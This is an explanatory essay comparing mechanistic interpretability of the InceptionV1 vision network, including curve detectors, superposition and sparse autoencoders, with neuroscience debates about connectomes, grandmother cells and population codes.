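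Olah had already reported such a test on dog heads in his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks made InceptionV1 misclassify animals facing right. This fits the account in *Zoom In* of separate left and right pathways, if the network still recognized animals facing left.

Finally, researchers everywhere can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew that unit 447 in layer mixed4c detects cars, and they had thousands of such "footholds" from which to explore neighbouring units. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell usually loses access to it soon afterwards, because the electrode has to come out or the animal dies. Neuroscientists can share a connectome, and the FlyWire community has contributed more than 100,000 labels to its map. But making the map required slicing up the brain, so nobody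 can record from those cells again. Researchers also need exact copies of a network to study the same one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* notes that a version converted to PyTorch, a different programming library, behaved differently from the original.

Olah added that experiments on networks have the ethical advantage of not harming animals. He also thought people should consider whether the networks themselves might at some point deserve moral concern.

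### How InceptionV1 builds a curve detector

The curve detectors are the best example of what researchers have learned from the weights. Their circuit has about 50,000 weights, but *Curve Circuits* explains most of it as one procedure repeated from layer to layer. Gabor filters combine into detectors of short lines. These combine into detectors of longer lines and small curves, which combine into the curve detectors in layer mixed3b. At each step, a unit receives positive input from detectors of the simpler shape at successive points along the shape it detects.

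Olah and colleagues show how an early curve detector in mixed3a connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both detect the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc across the grid, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later unit therefore responds most when many small curves line up along one larger curve. Because a curve changes direction along its length, an early detector tilted slightly to one side matches one end of the arc better than the other, and its positive weights are often larger at that end.

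Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. These weights probably correct a flaw in the early detectors. According to *Curve Detectors*, those in mixed3a have "echoes", weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b don't. For example, inhibition could remove an echo in a hypothetical later unit that detects shallow arches by checking three places along the arch. Each early detector gives 1 for its own kind of curve and 0.3 for the opposite kind, and the later unit has a constant of −0.5. At each place, early arch detectors have a weight of +1 and, with inhibition, early detectors of bowls (upside-down arches) have a weight of −1.

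| What is in the image | Output without inhibition | Output with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| An arch through all three places | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| A piece of arch at one place | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A bowl through all three places | 0.4 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the unit responds to a whole bowl almost as much as to a third of an arch. Inhibition lowers the total for the bowl to −2.6, which the ReLU turns into zero. This fits the finding that images with opposing curves push the real detectors furthest below zero.

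Detectors for different orientations have roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to match the curve each one prefers. If two detectors prefer curves 90 degrees apart, the second has roughly the first's weights rotated by 90 degrees, and they connect it to early detectors whose preferred orientations are also rotated by 90 degrees. Suppose each layer has detectors for ten orientations. Connecting every early detector to every later one takes 100 grids of 25 weights each, or 2,500 weights. If the pattern rotated perfectly, a researcher would need to understand only the ten grids that lead into one later detector, or 250 weights. The match can't be perfect on a square grid, because only quarter turns move every weight exactly onto another position.

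This simple account omits some parts of the circuit. For example, some units in conv2d2 respond best to several concentric curves of increasing size. Cammarata and colleagues believe these units help later detectors tolerate a wide range of curve sizes. Other units in that layer detect a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and they contribute to the comb-like lines in the optimized images.

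### Setting the weights by hand

The group made its handwritten curve detectors with a small Python program that filled in the weights of a new network without copying them from InceptionV1. According to Olah, the program rebuilt hundreds of units over five layers. The program could be short because the weights follow rules, and a single rule for lines or curves, combined with an angle, generates a whole family of units.

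The group tested the rebuilt detectors on drawn curves and also inserted them into InceptionV1. The second test is harder because the later layers had learned to use the original detectors. If the copies lacked something those layers rely on, the network's classifications should get worse.

One way to score this test is to compare the network's accuracy in three conditions:

share recovered = (accuracy with copies − accuracy with detectors removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with detectors removed)

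If the original network classifies 70 percent of images correctly, 68 percent without its curve detectors and 69.5 percent with the copies in their place, the copies have recovered 1.5 of the 2 lost points, or 75 percent. Even a perfect score would mean little if removing the detectors barely affected accuracy, which could happen if other units made up for the loss.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda summarized the result of hand-setting the curve detectors as "(mostly)" recovering the original performance in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems. This is encouraging but imprecise, and his list still includes the question of how much performance such detectors can recover.

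The copies also lack the originals' robustness to changes in colour and texture. This matters because a clean black curve on a white background is much easier to recognize than a curve in a photograph of fur or leaves. Nanda suggested adding colour as a next step.

Nanda also proposed testing the explanation with causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research. It replaces activity inside a network with activity from another input, which should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. For example, if colour doesn't matter to a curve detector, swapping in the activity that a blue curve evokes should not change the detector's response to an otherwise identical red curve. Nanda expected that applying this to images would take considerable thought, because it is hard to make images that differ in only one respect.

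### Connections between distant layers

Researchers can look up the weights between neighbouring layers, but the network doesn't store a number for a unit's effect on another unit several layers later. The Circuits group calculates this effect by multiplying the weights along each path between the two units and adding the products (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021, *Visualizing Weights*). The group calls the totals expanded weights. For example, if unit A has a weight of 2 into unit B, and B has a weight of 3 into unit C, then A's effect on C along this path is 6.

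The ReLU makes this an approximation. If B's total is negative for an image, B outputs zero, and a small change in A has no effect on C. The true effect of A on C is therefore 6 for some images and 0 for others. Each of the 256 units at a position in mixed3a can be on or off, so in principle there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Expanded weights avoid this problem by ignoring the ReLU or replacing it with a linear step.

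Expanded weights sometimes make a circuit easier to understand. Unit 208 in mixed3b receives its strongest inputs from five units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. A researcher who looked at these five separately might miss their combined effect. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together they make unit 208 respond to an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

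In other cases, expanded weights hide the circuit. Boundary detectors in mixed3b respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction, because they receive input from high-low frequency detectors of both kinds. If H stands for the amount of fine texture on each side, a simplified boundary detector computes:

response = max(0, H_left − H_right) + max(0, H_right − H_left)

With fine texture only on the left, the response is 1 + 0 = 1. Ignoring the ReLUs gives (1 − 0) + (0 − 1) = 0, and the terms cancel for any other image too. Someone reading the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture, one of the boundary detector's main cues, has no effect on it. Voss and colleagues suggest instead calculating the effect for a particular image, or finding the largest effect one unit can have on another. Both are better approximations for some purposes, but neither gives a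 single number that holds for every image.

Researchers also have to decide which weights to look at. Voss and colleagues usually started with the largest and stopped when it became impractical to continue. They wrote that they did not know how much the remaining small weights contribute, but suspected it could be a lot in polysemantic units. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) makes a related criticism of the group's car detector circuit. The published circuit shows how the unit combines windows, wheels and car bodies, but not why those connections should be chosen over all the others, or how much of the unit's original behaviour would survive if they were the only ones. Even if the circuit is right, it leaves open how the previous layer detects a wheel.

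Voss and colleagues note that researchers can easily observe every weight but struggle to work out what each one represents. The group therefore labels each unit with its optimized images. If a label is wrong, the explanation of every circuit that includes that unit may be wrong too.

### What wiring has told neuroscientists

In 1986 researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The Transmitter shows a later version as a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron, in which each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons. The matrix looks much like the table of weights for a layer of an artificial network.

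The worm's map did not by itself explain its behaviour, which is good evidence that a map of connections is not enough. It is weak evidence that complete access to a network's wiring will not explain the network, although people sometimes cite it for this. The worm's researchers did not have complete access in Olah's sense. Their map showed where neurons touch and roughly how many contacts they make, but not how each cell turns its inputs into a response, or how signalling chemicals that spread through the animal change what the circuits do. For InceptionV1, researchers have all the corresponding information.

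Research on flies shows how much a little information beyond the wiring can help. Xu (2026), in the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a model of the fly's visual system that researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and the University of Tübingen published in *Nature* in 2024. They started with the circuit's wiring and a guess that its purpose was to detect motion. They then trained the model to detect moving objects in videos, and the training supplied quantities missing from the wiring map. The model predicted each neuron's electrical activity, and the patterns agreed with recordings from flies responding to motion.

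This is impressive because the researchers predicted what each cell does without having to record from all of them. But they needed both the wiring and a hypothesis about what it is for, which supports the neuroscientists who advise interpretability researchers to ask what a system does before studying its parts. The trained network also doesn't explain how the fly detects motion. Someone who wants to know that would still have to work out what the network's weights mean, even though all of them are available.

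In September 2026, *Cell* published the connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it has 166,000 neurons. Neuroscientists can now compare it with FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain.

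In November, members of the Janelia team presented a model that extends the earlier approach to cover walking. They built a digital copy of a fly's body and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry signals back towards the brain. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating these artificial neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the connectome behind the model, called the approach very promising and wanted to try the model herself.

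The activation test is similar to the edits Olah described, since the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect on behaviour. The test shows only what the digital fly does, so it has the same limitation as an image optimized on a model of a cell. Experimenters would have to activate the same neurons in a living fly to check whether the real circuit works that way.

In mammals, wiring data covers much less. MICrONS, published in 2025, combines recordings with the wiring data that Hubel and Wiesel lacked, but researchers studying bipartite cells found suitable data there on the outgoing connections of only 19 neurons. In InceptionV1, a researcher can list the inputs and outputs of every early unit in seconds.

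Connectome researchers increasingly treat maps as a starting point. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, a Spanish news feature on the progress from flies to mice, reports growing evidence that understanding how a brain works takes much more than mapping it. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to make predictive models of neural circuits possible and to help create a new, function-based definition of "understanding" the brain.

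Anyone with InceptionV1's weights can calculate every unit's response to any image. If understanding a system only meant being able to predict its activity, the network would have been fully understood as soon as it was trained. Circuits researchers also want a description that a person can follow and use to predict the effect of a change without running the network.

### Is the problem access or ideas?

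Full access to the weights removes most limits on measurement. Critics reply that a bigger obstacle has always been researchers' lack of concepts for making sense of what they measure.

The curve detectors are the best evidence that access to the weights helps. Cammarata and colleagues worked out the detectors' procedure from the weights and tested it by building copies, neither of which Hubel and Wiesel could do for simple cells. The dog-head edit also gave a result that would have been hard to get in an animal. Research on flies provides some support too, since neuroscientists could predict the activity of individual cells once they had a good wiring map.

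The critics' best-known evidence is the microprocessor study, in which standard methods failed to explain the processor despite complete data. InceptionV1 provides more evidence. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The group had the same access to the other 7,000 but lacked a good idea of what many of them do, particularly the polysemantic ones. Olah also wrote in the slides that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

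*Curve Detectors* argues that full access protects researchers from serious oversights, because they can examine a unit in many ways and are unlikely to miss something big if the results all agree. That is reasonable when the question is what one unit does, but these methods all started with single units, so they could share a blind spot. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported additional curve features that filled gaps in the known set of orientations and that researchers could not see by examining individual units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) then argued that both the units and the 2024 features are fragments of a single structure that represents a curve's orientation. The weights had not changed since 2014, and researchers made these findings by dividing up the network's activity in new ways.

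This supports the critics' diagnosis more than their pessimism, because better concepts did lead to progress. With full access to the weights, researchers could try those concepts immediately on the same network, while a neuroscientist with an equally good idea might have to wait years for suitable recordings. Access also makes it easier to discover that an idea is wrong, although researchers still have to look for evidence against it.

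*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* had described the problem in similar terms in 2018. Brains are far more complex than artificial networks, but researchers in both fields struggle to analyse the representations they find, so limited access can't be the whole problem. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, the neuroscientist who attended Olah's Cosyne keynote answers three questions from the literature about what scientists could understand. The answer is no for a biologist studying a radio and for a neuroscientist studying a microprocessor, but "Maybe?" for a neuroscientist studying a chatbot.

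In 2020, Olah challenged the field to settle the matter by fully understanding one network, however much effort it took. He thought InceptionV1 was the obvious choice, but asked how anyone would formalize full understanding.

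## Is the single neuron the right unit of study?

The Circuits group catalogued InceptionV1 mostly one unit at a time. Such a catalogue explains the network only if single units are among its natural parts. Neuroscientists had debated for decades whether single cells are natural parts of a brain.

### The neuron doctrine and the grandmother cell

In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perception, which holds that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. They also describe the view of vision that grew out of it, in which a single cell at the end of the visual hierarchy can represent a whole object, such as a friend's face.

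The extreme version of the single-neuron view is the grandmother cell, which Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"*, defines as a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, specific and meaningful stimulus, such as the image of one's grandmother. The name started as a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s, about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed all of a patient's cells for his mother. The patient still knew what a mother was but had lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. According to Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, the idea lasted partly for lack of a better one, and even researchers who doubted that such cells existed admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer".

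In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from patients with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in their brains. One cell responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* adds that the cell did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, when Aniston was not in the picture.

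In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga reviews the grandmother cell alongside similar proposals by William James, Jerzy Konorski and Barlow. He has been cautious about calling the Aniston cell a grandmother cell, because researchers would be very unlikely to find one. If only one cell in a billion responded to Aniston, a researcher who recorded from 100 cells and showed the right picture would have one chance in ten million of finding it. Many cells therefore probably respond to her, and each probably responds to other things that researchers didn't show it. Researchers now usually call them concept cells.

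A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, since researchers define both as responding to one concept across different senses and views. It adds that if a single cell's activity has a meaning, the cell cannot be part of a population code. That seems too strict, because a cell that fires for either Aniston or Kudrow narrows down who is in the picture, and other cells can distinguish between the two.

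In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, several of whom also wrote the circuits papers, compared the human cells with units in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Like the Aniston cell, one CLIP unit responded to a cluster of associated things: photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". The parallel is limited, though, because this part of CLIP receives everything as pixels, even the written word, so "multimodal" means less here than it does for a cell that also responds to a spoken name. The human cells are also in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and not in visual cortex.

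### Population codes and mixed selectivity

The main alternative to the neuron doctrine is population coding, in which the pattern of firing across many cells represents a stimulus. Suppose one cell prefers stimuli at 0 degrees and another prefers 90 degrees, and each cell's firing, measured from a baseline, is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction. A stimulus at 30 degrees gives 0.87 in the first cell and 0.5 in the second. A stimulus at −30 degrees also gives 0.87 in the first cell but −0.5 in the second, so both responses are needed to tell the two stimuli apart.

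Each of these cells still has a preference that is easy to state, but cells with mixed selectivity often don't, because they respond to combinations of unrelated things. In 2013 researchers published an analysis of 237 cells from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The task had 24 conditions, combining four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two kinds of memory test. One cell responded to a particular first object, but more strongly in one kind of test.

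The researchers then removed the simple selectivity from the data. For the kind of test, for example, they added noise until each cell's average response was the same for both tests, while preserving the differences among the individual conditions. Later in the trial, a decoder could still be used to identify the monkey's test from the whole population, although a search for individual "test cells" would have found none.

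Mixing can also help the brain compute. Let x be 1 if the object is B and 0 if it is A, and let y be 1 for a recall test and 0 for a recognition test. Suppose a later cell should fire for B in recognition and for A in recall, but not for the other two combinations. No weighted sum of x and y with a threshold can do this, because if either input alone is enough to make the cell fire, both together will be too. Now add a mixed cell z that fires only for B in recall. Then x + y − 2z is 1 for the two combinations that should make the later cell fire and 0 for the other two.

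A simple downstream cell can make more such groupings when the mixing is more varied. The researchers expressed this as a number of dimensions, which could be at most 24 for the 24 conditions. Their estimate for the prefrontal cells reached that maximum, although it relied on extra simulated cells with the same statistics as the recorded ones. Simulated cells that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, the number of dimensions fell, even though the decoder could still identify both objects. This suggests that the mixing matters for behaviour, but the researchers did not manipulate the mixing to test this.

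It is still unclear how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, from 2022, found only a limited amount in prefrontal and parietal cortex. Both areas are far from V1, where Hubel and Wiesel's descriptions of single cells still work fairly well. In InceptionV1, too, early units may be easier to understand than later ones. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 80 percent of the early units but only about 30 percent of the whole network.

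### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah and colleagues also found mixed units, which they called polysemantic. One of them, unit 55 in layer mixed4e, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. They checked whether these have something in common that people overlook, but the optimized images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the unit seemed to respond to each separately. Such units are especially awkward when interpreting weights, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

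Olah and colleagues also found a hint of where polysemantic units come from. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of having its own car detector. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network store more features than it has units.

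A small example shows how this could work. Suppose unit P responds to long-snouted dogs and unit Q to short-snouted dogs, and a car activates both. Units in the next layer can then recover all three features:

car = max(0, P + Q − 1)

long-snouted dog = max(0, P − Q)

short-snouted dog = max(0, Q − P)

A car gives P = Q = 1, so the car unit outputs 1 and both dog units output 0. A long-snouted dog gives P = 1 and Q = 0, so only its own unit responds. The scheme fails if both kinds of dog appear at the same place, because the network would then detect a car and no dogs. Superposition therefore causes few errors when features rarely occur together. It also gets easier with more units, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

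Superposition and mixed selectivity can look identical in a recording of one unit, but they have different functions. The mixed cell in the prefrontal example adds information about a combination that later cells need. In superposition, the combination of cats and cars is meaningless, and later units have to separate the two.

In *Zoom In*, a feature can be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units in a layer, so it can be spread across units. This answers the charge that the group believed in grandmother cells. In practice, the group still studied units almost exclusively because it had no reliable way to find other directions. Researchers can optimize an image for a known direction or trace its weights much as they would for a unit, but a layer with hundreds of units has infinitely many directions.

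### Does removing selective units do more damage?

If selective units are a network's main working parts, removing them should do more harm than removing unselective ones. Two years before *Zoom In*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this using a measure adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

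A unit that averages 3 for pictures of cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying selective units, or the images that activate them most, might be misleading.

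This result is stronger evidence against a "cat unit" than against a curve detector. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and noted that they had not tested selectivity for features. Curves appear in cups, wheels and snakes, so a perfect curve detector would score low on their index. If general-purpose detectors like this matter most in early layers, that could explain the negative correlation.

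*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) challenged the conclusion on different grounds. It reported that removing a unit could badly affect a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on five classes out of a thousand, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. For comparison, the study also removed random directions, which are mixtures of units. Single units were more specialized for particular classes than random directions were, although the difference for overall accuracy was small. This leaves open whether well-chosen directions would be better than single units.

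By 2020 the literature on selectivity was contradictory, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggested that removing one unit at a time partly explained why. If two units do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. One study it reviews found that selectivity looked beneficial when the researchers removed increasing numbers of units together. Another, by Ukita in 2018, is closer to the circuits work because it measured selectivity for orientation. It found that removing strongly orientation-selective units harmed classification more than removing weakly selective ones.

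Later experiments disabled whole groups of units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learn without labels, by giving similar responses to different views of the same image. These networks developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and disabling each group caused a different kind of recognition failure. Selective units can therefore matter a great deal as a group even if no single one is essential.

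In the conference poster *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested whether category-selective units in artificial neural networks resemble the brain's category-selective regions. They used a standard brain-scanning test to look for these units in 35 models. All the trained models had them, and the untrained ones did not. The researchers then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs with responses in nine category-selective brain regions of eight people.

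| Comparison | Median correlation, one overall response per image | Median correlation, pattern of responses |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Models with people | 0.56 | 0.21 |

No model matched people as well as people matched one another. The human face region responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and a scene region responds less when the scene contains people. The models' units showed neither pattern. Their selective units were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions' responses. Two systems can both pass a test for "face selectivity" and respond quite differently to ordinary photographs, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons that rely only on that label.

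### What a preferred image leaves out

A label such as "face cell" usually comes from the images that excite a cell most. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied how responses change away from that peak. They found an image that strongly excited each neuron, which they called its prototype, and gradually changed it in many ways. The responses fell off smoothly, in a bell shape. On this account, an ordinary tuning curve is one slice through a landscape with many dimensions. They inferred from the shapes of the landscapes that neurons in higher visual areas are sensitive to more dimensions than neurons in V1.

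They concluded that a neuron is better viewed as signalling how far an image is from its prototype. In a simple version of this idea, where d is the distance and σ the width of the bell:

response = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

If σ is 1, every image at a distance of 1 gives a response of 0.61, whichever way it differs from the prototype. One neuron can't distinguish these images, but several neurons with different prototypes can, much as a navigator can work out a position from the distances to several landmarks. So a cell can have a meaningful preferred image and still be useful mainly as part of a population.

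A neuron's preferred image can also suggest the wrong feature. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used neurons' responses to guide two kinds of image generator, one better at textures and the other at objects. Many neurons in posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to the best images from both. They seemed to respond to small motifs that both images contained, so someone who saw only the object image might have mistaken a motif detector for an object detector.

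Researchers studying artificial networks have tested directly whether people can learn anything from such pictures. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, including the computational neuroscientists Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel, borrowed their method from psychophysics. In the 2023 version that Klindt and colleagues describe, each participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly.

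In several of these studies, photographs that excited a unit helped people more than optimized images did. This counts against the Circuits group's favourite tool, but photographs had an advantage because the new images people were tested on were also photographs. The group used optimization for a different purpose, to separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it, such as the clocks that excite a curve detector.

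Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious worry by building networks whose optimized images were unrelated to how their units respond to ordinary photographs. Hu and colleagues cite this work as a warning that a visualization can show compelling structure but have only a weak link to the network's computation. The worry applies mainly to the units that the group labelled after a quick look, and less to the thoroughly tested curve detectors.

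### Clusters that look more meaningful than units

If units are often the wrong directions, other directions should be easier to understand. Klindt and colleagues tested this in networks and brains. They replaced the human participants with a computer that used an established measure of visual similarity to choose whichever new image was more like the examples. Its choices agreed reasonably well with people's for early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

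They then scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that excited it most. The directions came from k-means, which sorts the network's activity patterns into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. In an early layer with 256 units, the clusters scored higher than the single units. They also scored higher than directions chosen by several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

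This is consistent with superposition but does not prove it. A network could store exactly 256 features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its units, and the clusters would still look better than the units. Klindt and colleagues got similar scores with 512 clusters, twice the number of units, which fits superposition better, unless some clusters were duplicates or fragments of the same feature. But clusters also beat units in untrained networks, which have not learned any features, so some of the advantage must come from the images, the architecture or the method.

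The same analysis gave similar results for brains. One set of recordings came from 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. The clusters' top images had recognizable themes, including faces, round objects and keyboard keys. Another set came from 159 cells in a face area. The team that first analysed those cells had concluded that single neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues agreed that some do, but found that clusters matched such properties better.

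They also analysed brain scans from eight people. Clusters transferred better between people and between sessions than individual scan locations did. Each location already averages over many neurons, so the result is weak evidence about single cells. It still raises a problem for universality, because a search for matching single units could miss a feature that two systems share but distribute differently over their cells.

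### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a practical way to look for directions in InceptionV1 itself. An autoencoder describes the activity x of a layer as:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how much of that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the description and a large sum of the f's, so most f's are zero for any given image.

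In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the model's five early layers, looking for up to eight times as many features as there were units. It found curve features that filled gaps between the known curve detectors, and others that closely matched those detectors.

Other features separated functions that the units had combined. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The Circuits group had tried and failed to categorize unit 44 in the second layer, which the autoencoder divided into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

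Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations, so it looked like a textbook example of superposition. The autoencoder found two ordinary curve features, as expected, but also a feature that still responded to both orientations. With a stronger penalty in training, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew. The double feature may have been a mistake, but the result also depended on a setting the researcher chose.

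The paper is a self-described very early report that offers examples rather than a systematic survey. Its main analysis of mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. When a later autoencoder covered all the branches, even the most localized feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on that branch, so the original analysis must have missed features that spread across several. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which have many more polysemantic units, and found that individual branches specialize there too.

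### Features that are not unique

The features that a sparse autoencoder produces are not a unique way to divide up a network's activity. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed this, and Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, while the spaces that groups of features span remain reproducible.

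The curve detectors suggest one reason. *Structuring Sparsity* used a method that can treat a small group of directions as one feature, and a single group recovered the whole range of curve orientations. In its simplest form, such a group could represent a curve at angle θ with the two numbers cos θ and sin θ, so that all curves form a circle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate directions. It could use eight or twelve, starting from any angle, and no choice would be more correct than another, though the directions would always lie in the same plane.

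The extra curve features from 2024 may therefore be additional samples from the same circle rather than missing parts of the network. *Structuring Sparsity* notes that we should expect an ordinary sparse method to break up a continuous property this way.

*Structuring Sparsity* also uses the group of directions to explain why the responses of some families of units repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Besides cos θ and sin θ, the group contains a faster-varying component, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Turning a curve by 180 degrees reverses the sign of the first pair but leaves the second unchanged, and these units respond to the second. Someone who studied them one at a time might describe each as a detector for two opposite curves and suspect superposition, when the units are responding to one regular property of the whole family.

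For curves, the families of neurons that Wandell emphasized now look like a better unit of study than the single neuron, but they may not be the best unit for every feature. For example, the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads across its dog detectors may well be a single direction, since a single neuron represented it one layer earlier.
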